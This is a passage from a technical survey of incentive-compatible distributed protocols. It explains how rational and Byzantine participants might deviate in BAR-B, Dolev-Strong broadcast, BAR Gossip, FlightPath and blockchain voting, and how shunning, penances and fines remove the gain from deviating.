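However, the altruists in the example do all the relaying. ATRB+ limits the burden by sharing the work fairly when the altruists' machines are busy, but Wong and Alvisi warn that even well-meaning participants may turn selfish if others blatantly take advantage of them. The BAR model leaves out this possibility because it treats each participant's type as fixed.

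### Leaving altruists out: the ByRa model

*Achieving State Machine Replication without Honest Players* (McMenamin, Daza and Pontecorvi, 2020) argues that a protocol that pays its participants in tokens should not count on any of them being altruistic. As the tokens gain value, participants forgo more money by obeying the rules when breaking them would be more profitable. In a large system, they can also tell themselves that their own deviation will make no difference. The paper's ByRa model therefore includes only Byzantine and rational participants.

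When following the protocol ties with other strategies for best, rational participants in the ByRa model choose among them at random, whereas in most models they follow the protocol. McMenamin and colleagues give the example of a game in which a player pays 1 token to guess a fair coin toss and receives 3 for a correct guess. A rational player picks heads half the time, so a protocol that needs everyone to pick heads has to pay more for a correct guess of heads than of tails.

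McMenamin and colleagues prove that a protocol has safety and liveness in this model if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Strong incentive compatibility.** In the long run, following the protocol gives a rational participant strictly more expected stake than any other strategy.
- **Fairness.** The Byzantine participants' share of the stake does not grow, except with negligible probability.

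Unfair rewards can gradually push the Byzantine share of coins over the limit of one third. Suppose Byzantine participants own 330 of 1,000 coins, just under the limit. If the protocol pays out 100 coins in rewards and they collect 40, they then own 370 of 1,100, which is more than a third.

McMenamin and colleagues then present Tenderstake, a modified version of the Tendermint voting protocol. They prove that it meets both conditions under partial synchrony if the Byzantine participants start with less than a third of the stake. *Marvel DC* (McMenamin and Daza, 2022) applies the same model to a marketplace where people pay to run calculations on strangers' computers.

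The model exposes a circular argument in some earlier work. According to McMenamin and colleagues, the original analysis of Fruitchain assumed that a majority follows the protocol, deduced that rewards are fair, and then used the fair rewards to argue that rational participants will follow the protocol. The argument fails if the majority is rational.

But the ByRa model makes its own questionable assumption, that rational participants believe everyone else is rational too. McMenamin and colleagues consider this the most cautious choice. They argue that if rational participants knew about the Byzantine ones, fear of a collapse would make all the rational participants follow the protocol, and the proofs would be trivial.

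Knowing about Byzantine participants does not always have this effect. In the last exchange, a player who suspects that the other is Byzantine gives up sooner. In the proof by Wong, Levy and colleagues about costly messages, Alice saves money by sending nothing to a Byzantine participant who never replies. A protocol that is secure when participants ignore the Byzantine ones may therefore fail when participants take them into account.

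The ByRa model also measures utility only in stake, which leaves out bets against the coin. Ford and Böhme conclude from the possibility of such bets that an open system cannot generally be secure if all its participants are either Byzantine or rational. They mention that one could avoid this conclusion by assuming that people join for the rewards and that most of them then behave honestly, but they point out that this amounts to assuming altruism.

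Ford and Böhme's argument casts doubt on the assumption by McMenamin and colleagues that less than a third of the stake is Byzantine, though it does not refute their theorem. And if altruists are as unreliable as McMenamin and colleagues believe, an open blockchain cannot count on them either. Its security then depends on attackers being unable to place large enough bets, which no protocol can ensure.

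### From file sharing to blockchains

Wong and Alvisi prove that altruists are necessary in the last exchange, while McMenamin and colleagues prove that a blockchain can work without them. The results are compatible because a blockchain can pay for visible actions such as voting. In the last exchange, only the requester can tell whether the data arrived, and the requester has nothing to offer in return. But if voting on a blockchain costs 0.01 coins and earns 1, a rational validator will vote even on its last day. The protocol can also keep a validator's deposit for a while after the validator leaves, in case evidence of misconduct is found.

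Some work on a blockchain is as private as the last exchange in the game. For instance, a newcomer needs another participant to send it the old blocks, and the ledger does not record who did. But the newcomer is better off than the requester in the game because it can ask more than one participant. If 5% of participants are altruistic and always answer, a newcomer who asks 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of reaching at least one altruistic participant, so it hardly matters whether the rational ones cooperate.

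A few altruists cannot replace a quorum. If 5% of validators are altruistic, the other 95% still decide which blocks become final. A later section covers how many altruists a voting protocol needs.

The number of altruists on a blockchain is also hard to estimate from experience with file sharing. Martin cites a finding that 66% of users of the file-sharing network Gnutella shared no files. Even if all the others were altruists, they gave up little more than some bandwidth, so their behavior is almost no evidence of how many validators would refuse a bribe worth more than their deposit.

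An analyst who relies on altruists may not notice that rational participants have replaced them. Assuming there are no altruists is usually safer, since a protocol that works when everyone is selfish will often work when some are not.

There are exceptions. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) notes that mixing altruistic and selfish agents can make a system perform significantly worse, although its altruists care about the general welfare, which is not the same as obeying a protocol. The overgenerous holders in the last exchange are another exception, and altruistic validators who check every block may tempt rational ones to skip the checks. An analyst who has proved a protocol secure without altruists should therefore repeat the analysis with some added.

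## Finding a deviation that pays: forwarding messages in a broadcast protocol

After deciding which types of participant to allow for, an analyst still has to find the deviations that would benefit the rational ones. In *BAR Primer* (2008), Clement and colleagues work through this search on one example. They take a protocol that tolerates Byzantine participants, find a way for a participant to save effort, show that the protocol can fail if everyone does the same, and repair it.

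In this protocol one participant, the leader, sends a value to all the others, for instance a new block. To deliver a value means to accept it as the outcome. The participants take turns as leader in an endless series of broadcasts, and each broadcast should have four properties:

- **Validity.** If a non-Byzantine leader sends a value, no non-Byzantine participant delivers a different one.
- **Integrity.** Each non-Byzantine participant delivers at most one value, which is either a value that the leader sent or the verdict "sender faulty".
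- **Agreement.** No two non-Byzantine participants deliver different values.
- **Termination.** Every non-Byzantine participant eventually delivers something.

### The Dolev-Strong protocol

Dolev and Strong published their solution in 1983. It requires a synchronous network and signatures that nobody can forge, and it takes f + 1 rounds:

- **Round 1.** The leader signs its value and sends it to everyone.
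- **Rounds 2 to f + 1.** A participant who accepted a new value in the previous round adds its own signature and forwards the value to everyone who has not yet signed it. In round i, participants accept a value only if it carries i different signatures, starting with the leader's. Nobody forwards more than two values, because two are enough to prove that the leader cheated.
- **Delivery.** A participant who has accepted exactly one value delivers it. A participant who has accepted none, or more than one, delivers "sender faulty".

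The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) shows why the protocol needs several signatures by describing an attack on a version that requires only the leader's. Suppose this version has two rounds and one Byzantine participant, the leader. The leader can stay silent in round 1 and send its value to a few participants in round 2. They accept it but have no time left to forward it, so everyone else delivers "sender faulty". In the real protocol, a value that arrives in the last round needs f + 1 signatures. Because at most f participants are Byzantine, at least one signature belongs to a non-Byzantine participant, who has already sent the value to everyone who had not signed it.

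In slightly simplified form, Clement and colleagues give a rational participant the utility

u = b × (successful broadcasts) + β × (own values delivered) − γ × (messages sent)

A broadcast is successful if it has integrity, agreement and termination. The leader earns the bonus β if the broadcast also has validity. Participants care about the long-run average and judge each strategy by its worst case.

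### Why one lazy participant does no harm

The protocol requires participants to forward a value to everyone, but if another round remains, reaching one obedient participant is enough, because that participant will forward the value to everyone else. Clement and colleagues therefore consider a lazy strategy, in which the leader sends its value to only f + 1 participants. A lazy participant who forwards a value that s others have signed sends it to only f + 1 − s of those who have not signed it. In the last round, when recipients can no longer forward anything, a lazy participant follows the protocol.

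The table gives the number of messages for ten participants with f = 2 when the leader is not Byzantine. The last row shows what happens if a participant tries to save one more message.

| Strategy | Sent as leader | Sent as non-leader | Agreement if everyone else obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obedient** | 9 | 8 | Guaranteed |
| **Lazy** | 3 | 2 | Guaranteed |
| **One recipient fewer than lazy** | 2 | 1 | Can fail |

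In general, an obedient leader sends n − 1 messages and a lazy one f + 1, while an obedient non-leader sends n − 2 and a lazy one f. If f stays fixed, the saving grows with n. With 100 participants and f still at 2, an obedient non-leader sends 98 messages and a lazy one sends 2.

Suppose Alice is lazy and everyone else is obedient or Byzantine. If Alice is the leader, at most two of the three participants who hear from her are Byzantine, so at least one forwards her value to the rest in round 2. If the leader is someone else and obedient, everyone has the value after round 1, so whether Alice forwards it makes no difference.

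The hardest case is when a Byzantine leader sends a value only to Alice. She forwards it to two others in round 2. Only one other participant is Byzantine, so at least one of the two is obedient and forwards the value to the rest in round 3. If Alice had sent it to only one participant, that one might have been Byzantine and kept silent. She would then have delivered the value while the others delivered "sender faulty", and she would have lost the benefit b.

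Alice therefore loses none of her benefits by being lazy. Suppose two of the ten participants are Byzantine and each participant leads once. In the eight broadcasts with non-Byzantine leaders, she sends 65 messages if she is obedient and 17 if she is lazy. A Byzantine leader can remove the saving in its own broadcast by making her forward its value in the last round, but it cannot make her send more messages than she would if she were obedient. So following the Dolev-Strong protocol is not a Nash equilibrium.

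### What happens when everyone is lazy

Now suppose that all eight non-Byzantine participants are lazy and that Alice is the leader.

1. In round 1, Alice sends her value to Bob and to the two Byzantine participants.
2. In round 2, Bob signs the value and forwards it to two participants, who happen to be the same two Byzantine ones. They forward nothing.
3. In round 3, Alice and Bob have nothing new to forward, and the Byzantine participants stay silent.

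Alice and Bob deliver the value, while the other six non-Byzantine participants deliver "sender faulty". If the value was a block, only Alice and Bob, of these eight, have added it to their ledgers.

If lazy participants chose their recipients at random and Byzantine participants only kept silent, agreement would fail in about 1.3% of broadcasts with non-Byzantine leaders. But lazy participants need not choose at random, and *A Theory of BAR Games* (Clement et al.) proves that agreement can fail in every broadcast.

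They expect all rational participants to become lazy, but they prove only that obedience is not an equilibrium, not that universal laziness is one. If Alice expects everyone else to be lazy, she can protect the broadcasts she leads by sending her value to all nine others, which takes six extra messages. Those messages are worth sending if a successful broadcast is valuable enough. Laziness may therefore not spread to everyone, but a designer still cannot count on obedience.

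Raising f would reduce the gain from laziness. With ten participants and f = 8, the lazy strategy is identical to the protocol, though each broadcast then takes nine rounds instead of three. But this works only if participants believe that as many as eight of them could be Byzantine, because a participant who expects no more than two can still send to just enough others to reach an obedient one.

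### The repaired protocol

Clement and colleagues point out that a participant who hears nothing from Bob cannot tell whether he is lazy or simply has nothing to forward. Even if it could tell, the protocol has no penalty for laziness. Their repaired protocol, Just TRB (for "terminating reliable broadcast"), makes three changes:

- **A fixed number of messages.** In every broadcast, each participant sends exactly two value messages to each of the others. A participant with fewer than two values to forward makes up the number with dummy messages in the last round, and these cost as much as real ones.
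- **Shunning.** A participant who receives fewer messages than it should stops sending anything to the offender, permanently.
- **Penances.** These are extra messages, sized so that a participant cannot save money by getting itself shunned by some of the others.

With this repair, if Bob forwards a value to only two participants, the others notice by the end of the broadcast and shun him. The repair roughly doubles the traffic. With ten participants, each sends 18 value messages per broadcast. In the original protocol, an obedient participant sends 8 or 9 when the leader is not Byzantine.

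To prove that no deviation raises a participant's average payoff, Clement and colleagues have to cover every possible strategy, so they sort strategies by their long-run effect on the participant's partnerships. Once two participants stop cooperating, they never resume, so after some time nobody loses any more partners. Because the series of broadcasts is endless, the average payoff depends only on what happens after that point.

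For ten participants with f = 2, the comparison over ten broadcasts is as follows:

- **Alice obeys.** In the worst case, both Byzantine participants refuse to deal with her. She still receives the full benefit of β + 10b, and her messages to the other seven cost 180γ, including penances.
- **Alice deviates but keeps at least one partner.** Suppose the Byzantine participants shun her whatever she does. Her benefit is at most β + 10b, and her costs are at least 180γ, because penances cancel out whatever she saves by having fewer partners.
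- **Alice deviates and loses every partner.** She sends nothing and pays nothing, but she no longer learns what the others deliver. She can agree with them only when she is the leader, because they hear nothing from her and everyone delivers "sender faulty". This earns her at most b.

Obedience is therefore at least as good as any deviation if β + 10b − 180γ ≥ b, or

β + 9b ≥ 180γ

If leaders get no bonus, a successful broadcast has to be worth at least 20 times the cost of sending one message. With 100 participants, that minimum rises to 200 times the cost, because each participant has more partners to send messages to.

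### What the repair depends on

The proof shows that Alice cannot gain by deviating, but not that she would lose. If she falls out with one obedient participant, her worst-case payoff may stay the same, so the result relies on the convention that rational participants follow the protocol when deviating gives the same payoff. It also relies on the worst-case rule, since a theorem by Wong and colleagues rules out (k,t)-robustness when sending messages lowers the sender's payoff. Because payoff is measured as a long-run average, the proof does not cover a participant who plans to leave soon.

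It does not cover coalitions either. Alice and Bob could agree to stop sending each other dummy messages and not to shun each other for it. Nobody else would notice, no information would be lost, and both would save money. *Model Checking Coalition Nash Equilibria in MAD Distributed Systems* (Mari, Melatti and colleagues, 2009) mentions a similar weakness in the streaming protocol BAR Gossip, which is an equilibrium if participants act alone but not if large enough groups collude.

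Permanent shunning is also harsh on a participant whose machine fails briefly. In *Who Needs Consensus?*, Georghiades, Streit and Garg (2021) use a milder rule in a payment system called Hearsay. A participant who does not receive an expected message stops sending to the offender, but only for broadcasts by the same sender and only until the missing message arrives.

Hearsay also gives participants less reason to leave the work to others. They earn transaction fees when payments go through, which requires a quorum of 2f + 1. With ten participants and f = 3, the quorum is seven, so if the three Byzantine participants stay silent, all of the other seven have to respond. A participant who plans for this worst case therefore cannot assume that the others will reach the quorum without it. Like Just TRB, however, Hearsay assumes that rational participants do not collude.

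Detecting laziness is harder when messages may arrive late. *SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026) describes this problem in the Tendermint voting protocol. The next proposer rewards validators who announce that a block is final, so a validator can collect the reward without having voted on the block. In a proposed remedy, each announcement lists the validators whose votes its sender saw, and the proposer pays only those who appear on at least f + 1 lists, so that at least one of those lists comes from a non-Byzantine validator. But an obedient validator whose votes arrive late may still miss out on its reward. The proof that the remedy is eventually fair also assumes that the lists are enough to tell correct from Byzantine behaviour.

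### A procedure for finding deviations

The Dolev-Strong example suggests a procedure that works for other protocols too:

1. **State the game.** Write down what participants can do, what they gain, what they pay and what they expect of the Byzantine ones. If the analyst leaves out message costs here, the lazy strategy will appear to gain nothing.
2. **List the deviations.** For each action in the protocol, consider what would happen if a participant skipped it, delayed it, changed its content or did it for fewer recipients.
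3. **Test each deviation alone.** Assume that all the other non-Byzantine participants follow the protocol, and check whether the deviation raises the participant's utility.
4. **Test the profitable deviations together.** Assume that every rational participant adopts them, and check whether the protocol still has the properties it needs.

The analyst has to test the lazy strategy both for one participant and for everyone together. The first test shows that being lazy benefits a participant, which gives a reason to expect it, but the harm appears only in the second. After a repair, the analyst has to list deviations again, because the new protocol adds actions that participants might skip, such as sending dummy messages.

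*Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (2019) gives such a list for validators who can check a block and then vote on it. One option is to check the block but not vote. Suppose checking costs 2, voting costs 1 and the reward is 10. If the proposer is rational, a validator who follows the protocol earns 7, while one who checks but doesn't vote loses 2. The analyst can rule out that deviation and focus on more tempting ones, such as voting without checking.

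The program by Mari and colleagues can do part of the search. It takes a finite model of a protocol and determines whether any coalition up to a given size can gain more than a chosen amount by deviating. It could check a model with 16 participants and coalitions of up to two within 30 hours. The analyst doesn't have to list strategies by hand, but the program covers only the actions and payoffs that the analyst put in the model.

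A protocol that survives arbitrary behaviour by some participants may still fail when participants are selfish. The proof of fault tolerance covers at most f deviating participants, but a profitable deviation may attract every rational participant. Skipping the search for such deviations because a protocol is fault-tolerant is therefore a common mistake. Mari and colleagues separate two tasks for this reason: showing that a protocol works if rational participants follow it, and showing that they will follow it.

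Fault tolerance can weaken the incentive to follow a protocol. The Dolev-Strong protocol has to work when any two of the ten participants fail, so it cannot depend on any one participant's forwarding. This redundancy lets Alice safely skip forwarding.

Bitcoin has a similar problem, since miners forward one another's blocks without being paid for it. *On the Incentive Compatibility of Block Propagation in Bitcoin* (Maeda, Sakurai and colleagues, 2026) finds that a miner can even increase its share of the rewards by not forwarding them. Its competitors then receive one another's blocks later, which leads to more accidental forks among them and wastes more of their blocks. In a simplified game where miners choose only whether to forward others' blocks, it is an equilibrium for no miner to forward them.

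The gain is small, however. Under Bitcoin's rule for ties, their formula implies that a miner's income rises by about 0.013% if it delays blocks by one second from one competitor to another, when each competitor has 20% of the mining power. Miners with less than half the power also have good reason to spread their own blocks quickly. Most of the computers that forward blocks may not belong to miners. In the Bitcoin-like network that Maeda and colleagues simulated, 23,000 of the 24,000 computers did no mining, so they had no mining rewards to gain by holding blocks back.

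## Changing the protocol so that deviation does not pay: the BAR-B backup service

The repaired broadcast protocol relies on shunning and penances, which Aiyer and colleagues had already used in their 2005 backup service, BAR-B. They started from Castro and Liskov's protocol, in which participants agree on a single sequence of commands even if up to f of them are Byzantine. A blockchain does the same with blocks. Aiyer and colleagues changed the steps at which a selfish participant could gain by disobeying the protocol.

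They define two standards that a protocol can meet:

- **IC-BFT** (incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerant). The protocol has the safety and liveness properties it needs, and every rational participant does best by following it exactly.
- **BART** (Byzantine altruistic rational tolerant). The protocol has those properties even if rational participants deviate in every way that benefits them.

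Every IC-BFT protocol is also BART, because its rational participants have no reason to deviate. Martin's ATRB+ is BART but not IC-BFT, because its rational participants falsely claim to be busy, yet everyone still accepts the same message. The Dolev-Strong protocol is neither, because rational participants benefit from lazy forwarding, which can break agreement. Aiyer and colleagues designed the agreement protocol at the core of BAR-B to be IC-BFT.

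### Taking turns, and one extra participant

BAR-B's members decide on commands one at a time. For each decision, a member called the sender proposes a command, and the others confirm in several steps that they have received it. If the sender takes too long, the others send timeout messages that put a new leader in charge. The new leader asks the other members what they have seen. If any member who replies has the sender's command, the leader must complete the decision with that command. Otherwise, the leader proposes an empty result.

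In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one leader proposes everybody's commands until the others find it faulty or slow. A rational leader would have no reason to propose other participants' commands. In BAR-B, participants take turns as sender and propose their own commands, so everyone gains from keeping the system running. Rotation also limits the damage from a Byzantine leader that works just fast enough to avoid a timeout.

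Aiyer and colleagues first tried a design in which a new leader could propose its own command after a timeout. They found that a selfish leader might delay progress by proposing its own command instead of the sender's, so they removed the option.

The sender has a conflict of interest too, because it wants its command to be chosen, while the others only want the decision finished so that their own turns come. In a longer technical report, Aiyer and colleagues describe a case in which the first replacement leader has not seen the sender's command and proposes the empty result. The sender might then send a timeout message early, hoping that the next leader will have seen the command. It might also pretend to the next leader that it never received the empty proposal.

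BAR-B therefore lets the sender propose once and excludes it from all later steps. This leaves n − 1 participants to form quorums, so the usual minimum of 3f + 1 applies to n − 1 instead of n, which means n ≥ 3f + 2. With 100 participants, the protocol tolerates 32 Byzantine ones instead of 33.

### Punishing silence

Signatures make some misconduct easy to prove. If Bob signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply that contains the wrong data, the two messages together show that he broke his promise. Silence is harder to punish, because nobody else can tell whether Bob failed to send a message or Alice is lying about not receiving it.

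In BAR-B, Alice can respond without convincing anyone else. She keeps a queue of messages for Bob, with placeholders for the messages she expects from him. When she reaches a placeholder, she sends him nothing more until the expected message arrives. This is milder than the permanent shunning in Just TRB.

Suppose there are eight participants and f = 2. A sender needs confirmations from n − f − 1 = 5 of the other seven. If Bob skips a message to Alice, she stops answering him. In the worst case, the two Byzantine participants ignore him as well, leaving four who answer, one too few for him to propose commands. Aiyer and colleagues treat this as an infinite loss because he loses every future benefit of the service, so no saving on messages can justify the risk.

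Storing unsent messages for a silent participant takes up space, so after a week BAR-B's participants refuse all further contact with it and add it to a list of bad participants. Each sender publishes its list with its proposal. If a participant appears on the lists of f + 1 senders, everybody else stops dealing with it too. At least one of those senders is not Byzantine, so the Byzantine participants cannot expel anyone by themselves.

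The lists also allow a smaller quorum of (n + f)/2, rounded up. With 20 participants and f = 2, a sender needs 11 confirmations instead of 17, so the system can keep working with up to eight of the other participants silent, rather than two. Bob could now reach a quorum without Alice, but he still has a reason to send her every message. If he skips one, she and the two Byzantine participants may all put him on their lists, which is enough to expel him.

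### Removing the gain from lies and delays

Some steps of the protocol offer a choice, and a selfish participant will pick the option that uses the fewest resources. When a new leader asks what a participant has received, the truthful answer may be a long command, while "nothing" would use less bandwidth. BAR-B pads the empty answer to the length of the longest permitted command, so a participant can't save bandwidth by lying.

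Participants can also gain by delaying a timeout message, because the others may reach a decision in the meantime and make the message unnecessary. Each participant therefore records whose timeout messages came too early or too late by its own clock, and publishes the record when it is next the sender. Everyone on the record has to send penance messages to all participants except the sender. The sender is excluded because receiving messages uses resources, so a sender who had to receive penances would have a reason not to report anyone.

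The penance has to use more resources than a participant can expect to save by waiting. Suppose waiting has a 20% chance of avoiding messages that use 10 units of resources, but raises the chance of a penance by 50 percentage points. The expected saving is 2 units, so the penance must use more than 4.

### A witness for unanswered requests

Members of BAR-B also have to answer one another's requests. If Alice asks Bob for a piece of her backup and hears nothing, she cannot prove that he received the request. A witness whom everyone trusted could settle the dispute, and the members create one by keeping a joint record of requests and answers:

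1. Alice submits her request to the agreement protocol as a command. It then appears in every member's copy of the record, including Bob's.
2. Bob submits his answer in the same way. He has to return the data, or show that the 30-day storage period is over or that Alice has replaced the data. Any other signed answer is proof of misconduct.
3. If Bob misses the deadline, f + 1 members sign a statement that he did not respond. Alice can use it as proof, and the members evict him.

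Sending whole files through the record would be slow, so Alice normally submits only a summary to it and sends the full request directly to Bob. If he ignores it, she submits the full request to the record, where answering uses more of his resources. Her threat to do so is credible because she can have only a limited number of requests open and cannot close this one without either his answer or the full request. When Aiyer and colleagues stored a 2 MB file, the shortcut reduced the time by 40% and the traffic by a factor of five.

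The record also helps with jobs that nobody wants to do, such as auditing. Members must regularly submit the results of an audit, which checks that others are not using more than their share of storage.

### The proof for the timeout message

To show that the protocol is IC-BFT, Aiyer and colleagues prove that it works if all non-Byzantine participants follow it, and then test deviations by one participant at a time. In the technical report, they go through 11 kinds of message and consider leaving each one out, changing its contents or sending it at another time. They also consider sending extra messages. For the timeout message, the argument is as follows:

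| Deviation | Why it does not pay |
|---|---|
| **Not sending it** | The new leader expects the message and will ignore the participant, who then risks exclusion. |
| **Changing its contents** | It contains only a turn number and a signature, so any change amounts to a malformed, repeated or early message. |
| **Sending it early** | The empty result may replace the sender's command, but it takes just as much bandwidth, and the sender will propose the command again. |
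| **Sending it late** | The expected penance costs more than the expected saving. |
| **Sending extra copies** | Recipients treat anyone who sends an unexpected message as Byzantine. |

The argument about early messages would fail for the sender, who cares which result wins, so the sender is not allowed to send timeout messages.

The proof mostly takes messages one at a time, so it does not directly rule out a plan that combines several deviations. The later proof for Just TRB is stronger in this respect because it compares whole strategies. The proof for BAR-B also depends on participants planning for the worst case. If Bob knew that the Byzantine participants would keep answering him, he could skip his messages to Alice and still collect confirmations from the other six, one more than he needs.

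### How the prototype performed

Aiyer and colleagues tested a prototype written in Java on 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 computers with 1 GB of memory, connected by a 100 Mbit/s local network. One decision took less than 60 milliseconds with five participants and about 175 milliseconds with 23. They report an overall speed of about 15 requests per second. A sender can bundle several commands into one proposal.

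In a group of 11, one member backed up 100 MB to the other ten in 219 seconds and retrieved it in 90. Recovering everything after a disk failure took just under six minutes. BAR-B encodes the data as ten pieces, any seven of which can restore it, so the backup survives the failure of three members. Tolerating f Byzantine participants requires at least 3f + 2 members, so eleven is the smallest group that can tolerate three.

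Castro and Liskov's protocol needed only 15 milliseconds per decision on slower computers. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the digital signatures that BAR-B requires, which take longer to compute than the authentication codes in the older protocol. BAR-B is fast enough for backups. The designers also envisioned using it in a dormitory of 500 students, but a group that large would have to split into units of 10 to 30. They left communication between the units for future work.

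### BAR Gossip and FlightPath

BAR-B's agreement protocol involves every participant in every decision, which is too slow for live video. *BAR Gossip*, published by Li, Clement and colleagues in 2006, described a streaming system in which participants trade pieces of video in pairs. Gossip protocols usually let participants choose partners at random, but a selfish participant could contact extra partners undetected. In BAR Gossip, a participant's signature on the round number determines its partner. Each participant has only one valid signature per round, so it cannot choose its partner, and the partner can check that the contact is legitimate.

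The two partners then trade equal numbers of pieces. They exchange the encrypted pieces first and the keys afterwards, so neither can benefit before doing most of the work. Li and colleagues prove that following these steps is a Nash equilibrium if participants consider each exchange in isolation.

Participants who have fallen behind have little data to trade, so a second type of exchange lets them send back junk data. The junk is larger than real data so that nobody prefers to send it. Li and colleagues could not prove that rational participants would follow this part of the protocol, so they compared six strategies in a test with 45 computers. The closest alternative to following the protocol was sending junk whenever possible, which gave similar video quality but used 317 kbit/s of upload bandwidth, compared with 300 kbit/s for following the protocol.

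When 20% of participants were Byzantine, the others still received over 93% of the video on time, which Li and colleagues count as a success. But in a simulation where half the participants colluded, obedient participants also received 93% on average, and they call that video unusable.

Two years later, in *FlightPath*, Li, Clement and colleagues dropped the requirement that participants never gain by deviating. They point out that BAR-B and BAR Gossip waste bandwidth on junk data, adapt poorly to changing conditions and do not let people join or leave freely. FlightPath, their streaming system, gives participants some choice of partners, allows slightly unequal trades and lets anyone who falls behind make extra trades. This creates small opportunities to cheat. For example, a participant can claim too early that it is running out of possible partners, which makes others more likely to accept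 it as a partner.

Li and colleagues accept such opportunities up to the limit mentioned earlier, a 10% gain in utility. Utility here is the value of the video minus the cost of uploading data to others. If interruptions are negligible, the largest possible gain is

ε = (1 − b)/(c − 1)

where c is the value of the video divided by the cost of following the protocol, and b is the fraction of that cost that the best cheat still has to pay. They find that the gain stays within 10% if c is at least 3.36, which implies that a cheat can save about 24% of the cost. If following the protocol costs 1 and the video is worth 3.36, an obedient viewer's utility is 2.36, and a saving of 0.24 raises it by 10%. For a viewer who values the video at only 2, the same saving would raise utility by 24%.

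The extra flexibility made the system work much better. In tests with 517 participants, 98% received every packet of an hour-long video, and nobody missed more than six seconds. A group of 443 had no interruptions when 10% of participants carried out the most harmful attack that Li and colleagues had found. People could also join and leave, though newcomers waited too long for a reliable picture when turnover was high.

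The 10% limit is no longer realistic once somebody publishes a modified program. Li and colleagues mention one such program, KaZaA Lite, which exaggerated file-sharers' contributions to get them better service. The limit is even less convincing for a blockchain, because a validator that makes $1 million a year could use an extra $100,000 to hire a programmer, while a viewer may not care about saving some bandwidth.

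### Which devices suit a blockchain

Martin, one of BAR-B's designers, later worked with Jung to sketch a blockchain version of its agreement protocol in *Rationality-proof consensus*. Participants still take turns, which suits a blockchain because each proposer can earn rewards. The ledger can serve as the witness because it is already a joint record. A smart contract could, for instance, slash Bob's deposit if his answer does not appear in the ledger by a deadline. But Bob must be able to get his answer in. Every member of BAR-B has a turn as sender, whereas a blockchain user who is not a validator depends on validators to include his answer, and an enemy could bribe them to leave it out.

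Other mechanisms rely on the trusted authority that gave each member of BAR-B a single identity. *Rationality-proof consensus* replaces the authority with a small deposit and an identifier built into each computer's hardware, but a rich participant can still get many identities by buying many computers. This weakens the 3f + 2 rule. The extra participant adds little overhead, but if the sender's owner runs ten validators, excluding one leaves nine that can still interfere.

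Withholding messages from silent participants works best in a small committee whose members all need one another. On an open blockchain, a participant can get the ledger from somebody else, and one who is about to leave has no reason to fear exclusion. The threat of losing a deposit works better there, because even a participant who is leaving wants it back. Fines in coins are also better than penance messages, which waste everyone's bandwidth.

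On a blockchain, the fines would have to be larger than BAR-B's penances, because part of BAR-B's proof for the timeout message doesn't hold there. In BAR-B, only the sender cares whether its command wins. But if a block with 50 coins in transaction fees fails, the next proposer can put the same transactions in its own block and collect the fees. It therefore has a reason to send its timeout message early, and the fine for bad timing has to outweigh the fees it could expect to gain.

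The shared lists of bad participants are the riskiest mechanism to copy. *Rationality-proof consensus* uses a similar rule against gatekeeping. If a proposer leaves out a newcomer's request to join, the participants who forwarded the request can accuse it, and the proposer loses the block reward after f + 1 accusations. The proposer cannot blame a lack of space, because these requests do not count towards the block size limit.

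With 100 participants and f = 33, it takes 34 accusers to punish someone. This protects the innocent only if rational participants do not collude. Both designs assume this by counting colluders as Byzantine. In BAR-B, members have little reason to expel someone who reliably stores their files. But on a blockchain, expelling validators leaves more rewards for the rest, so 34 validators could profit by colluding to make false accusations. Slashing only on signed proof prevents this, but it cannot punish validators for staying silent.

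Equal-sized messages are easy to adopt, because a vote needs to contain only a short code that identifies the block. But they do not stop validators from voting without checking the block.

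## Making participants check the blocks they approve

A vote for a block should mean that the voter has checked it. Checking can take a lot of computation, because a block may contain smart contracts that each voter has to rerun to confirm the results. Everyone benefits from a ledger without invalid transactions, including voters who skip the work, so a rational participant would rather sign the block and leave the checking to others.

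This is the verifier's dilemma, which Luu, Teutsch and colleagues described in 2015. Truebit, a company Teutsch founded, calls their paper the first academic work about Ethereum.

In simulations of Ethereum, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that the dilemma gets worse when fewer transactions are invalid, and that small miners have more reason to skip checks than large ones. *It Takes Two* (2024) states as a theorem that no system of rewards and penalties has a Nash equilibrium in which the people who produce results are always honest and those who verify them always check. If nobody ever cheats, a verifier can skip the check to save effort without missing anything.

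### The endorsement game

In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard and colleagues use their worst-case equilibrium, BARNE, to study the dilemma in a quorum protocol. In each round, the protocol picks a participant at random to propose a block. The others decide, without seeing one another's choices, whether to check the block and whether to approve it. If at least q of them approve, the block joins the ledger. Otherwise a new round begins with another proposer.

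A rational participant's payoff is

u = A × (E × R − I × L) − C × c

A is 1 if the ledger accepts the block, E is 1 if the participant approved it, I is 1 if the block is invalid, and C is 1 if the participant checked it. Each is 0 otherwise. R is the reward for approving an accepted block, and c is the cost of checking. L is what every participant loses when the ledger accepts an invalid block, because the damage to the blockchain's reputation lowers the value of their coins. Reynouard and colleagues assume that L is much larger than R, and R much larger than c.

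This gives six strategies, but a rational participant can discard three. Checking a block and then ignoring the result wastes c, whether the participant always approves or never does. Checking and approving only invalid blocks gives up the rewards for valid ones, though it is the most harmful strategy a Byzantine participant can choose. The remaining strategies are to check and approve only valid blocks, as the protocol requires, to approve without checking, or to do nothing.

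| Block | Check | Approve blindly | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, has enough votes if the participant approves** | R − c | R | 0 |
| **Valid, rejected anyway** | −c | 0 | 0 |
| **Invalid, rejected anyway** | −c | 0 | 0 |
| **Invalid, accepted anyway** | −L − c | R − L | −L |
| **Invalid, accepted only if the participant approves** | −c | R − L | 0 |

Blind approval pays more than checking in every row except the last, where the participant's own vote puts an invalid block into the ledger.

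Suppose the reward R is 1, the cost c of checking a block is 0.1, and one rational participant votes alongside 99 altruistic ones. Every block is valid and gets accepted, so the rational participant earns 0.9 per block by checking and 1 by approving blindly. If a few Byzantine participants joined and proposed some invalid blocks, the altruistic participants would reject those blocks without the rational participant's help, so it would still approve blindly.

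### Three designs compared

Reynouard and colleagues work out which strategies are equilibria for every mix of Byzantine, rational and altruistic participants, both in the standard protocol and in two modified versions.

The first modification is a fine, F, for approving an invalid block. The signed approval and the block are the evidence, so the protocol can slash the voter's deposit even if the ledger rejected the block.

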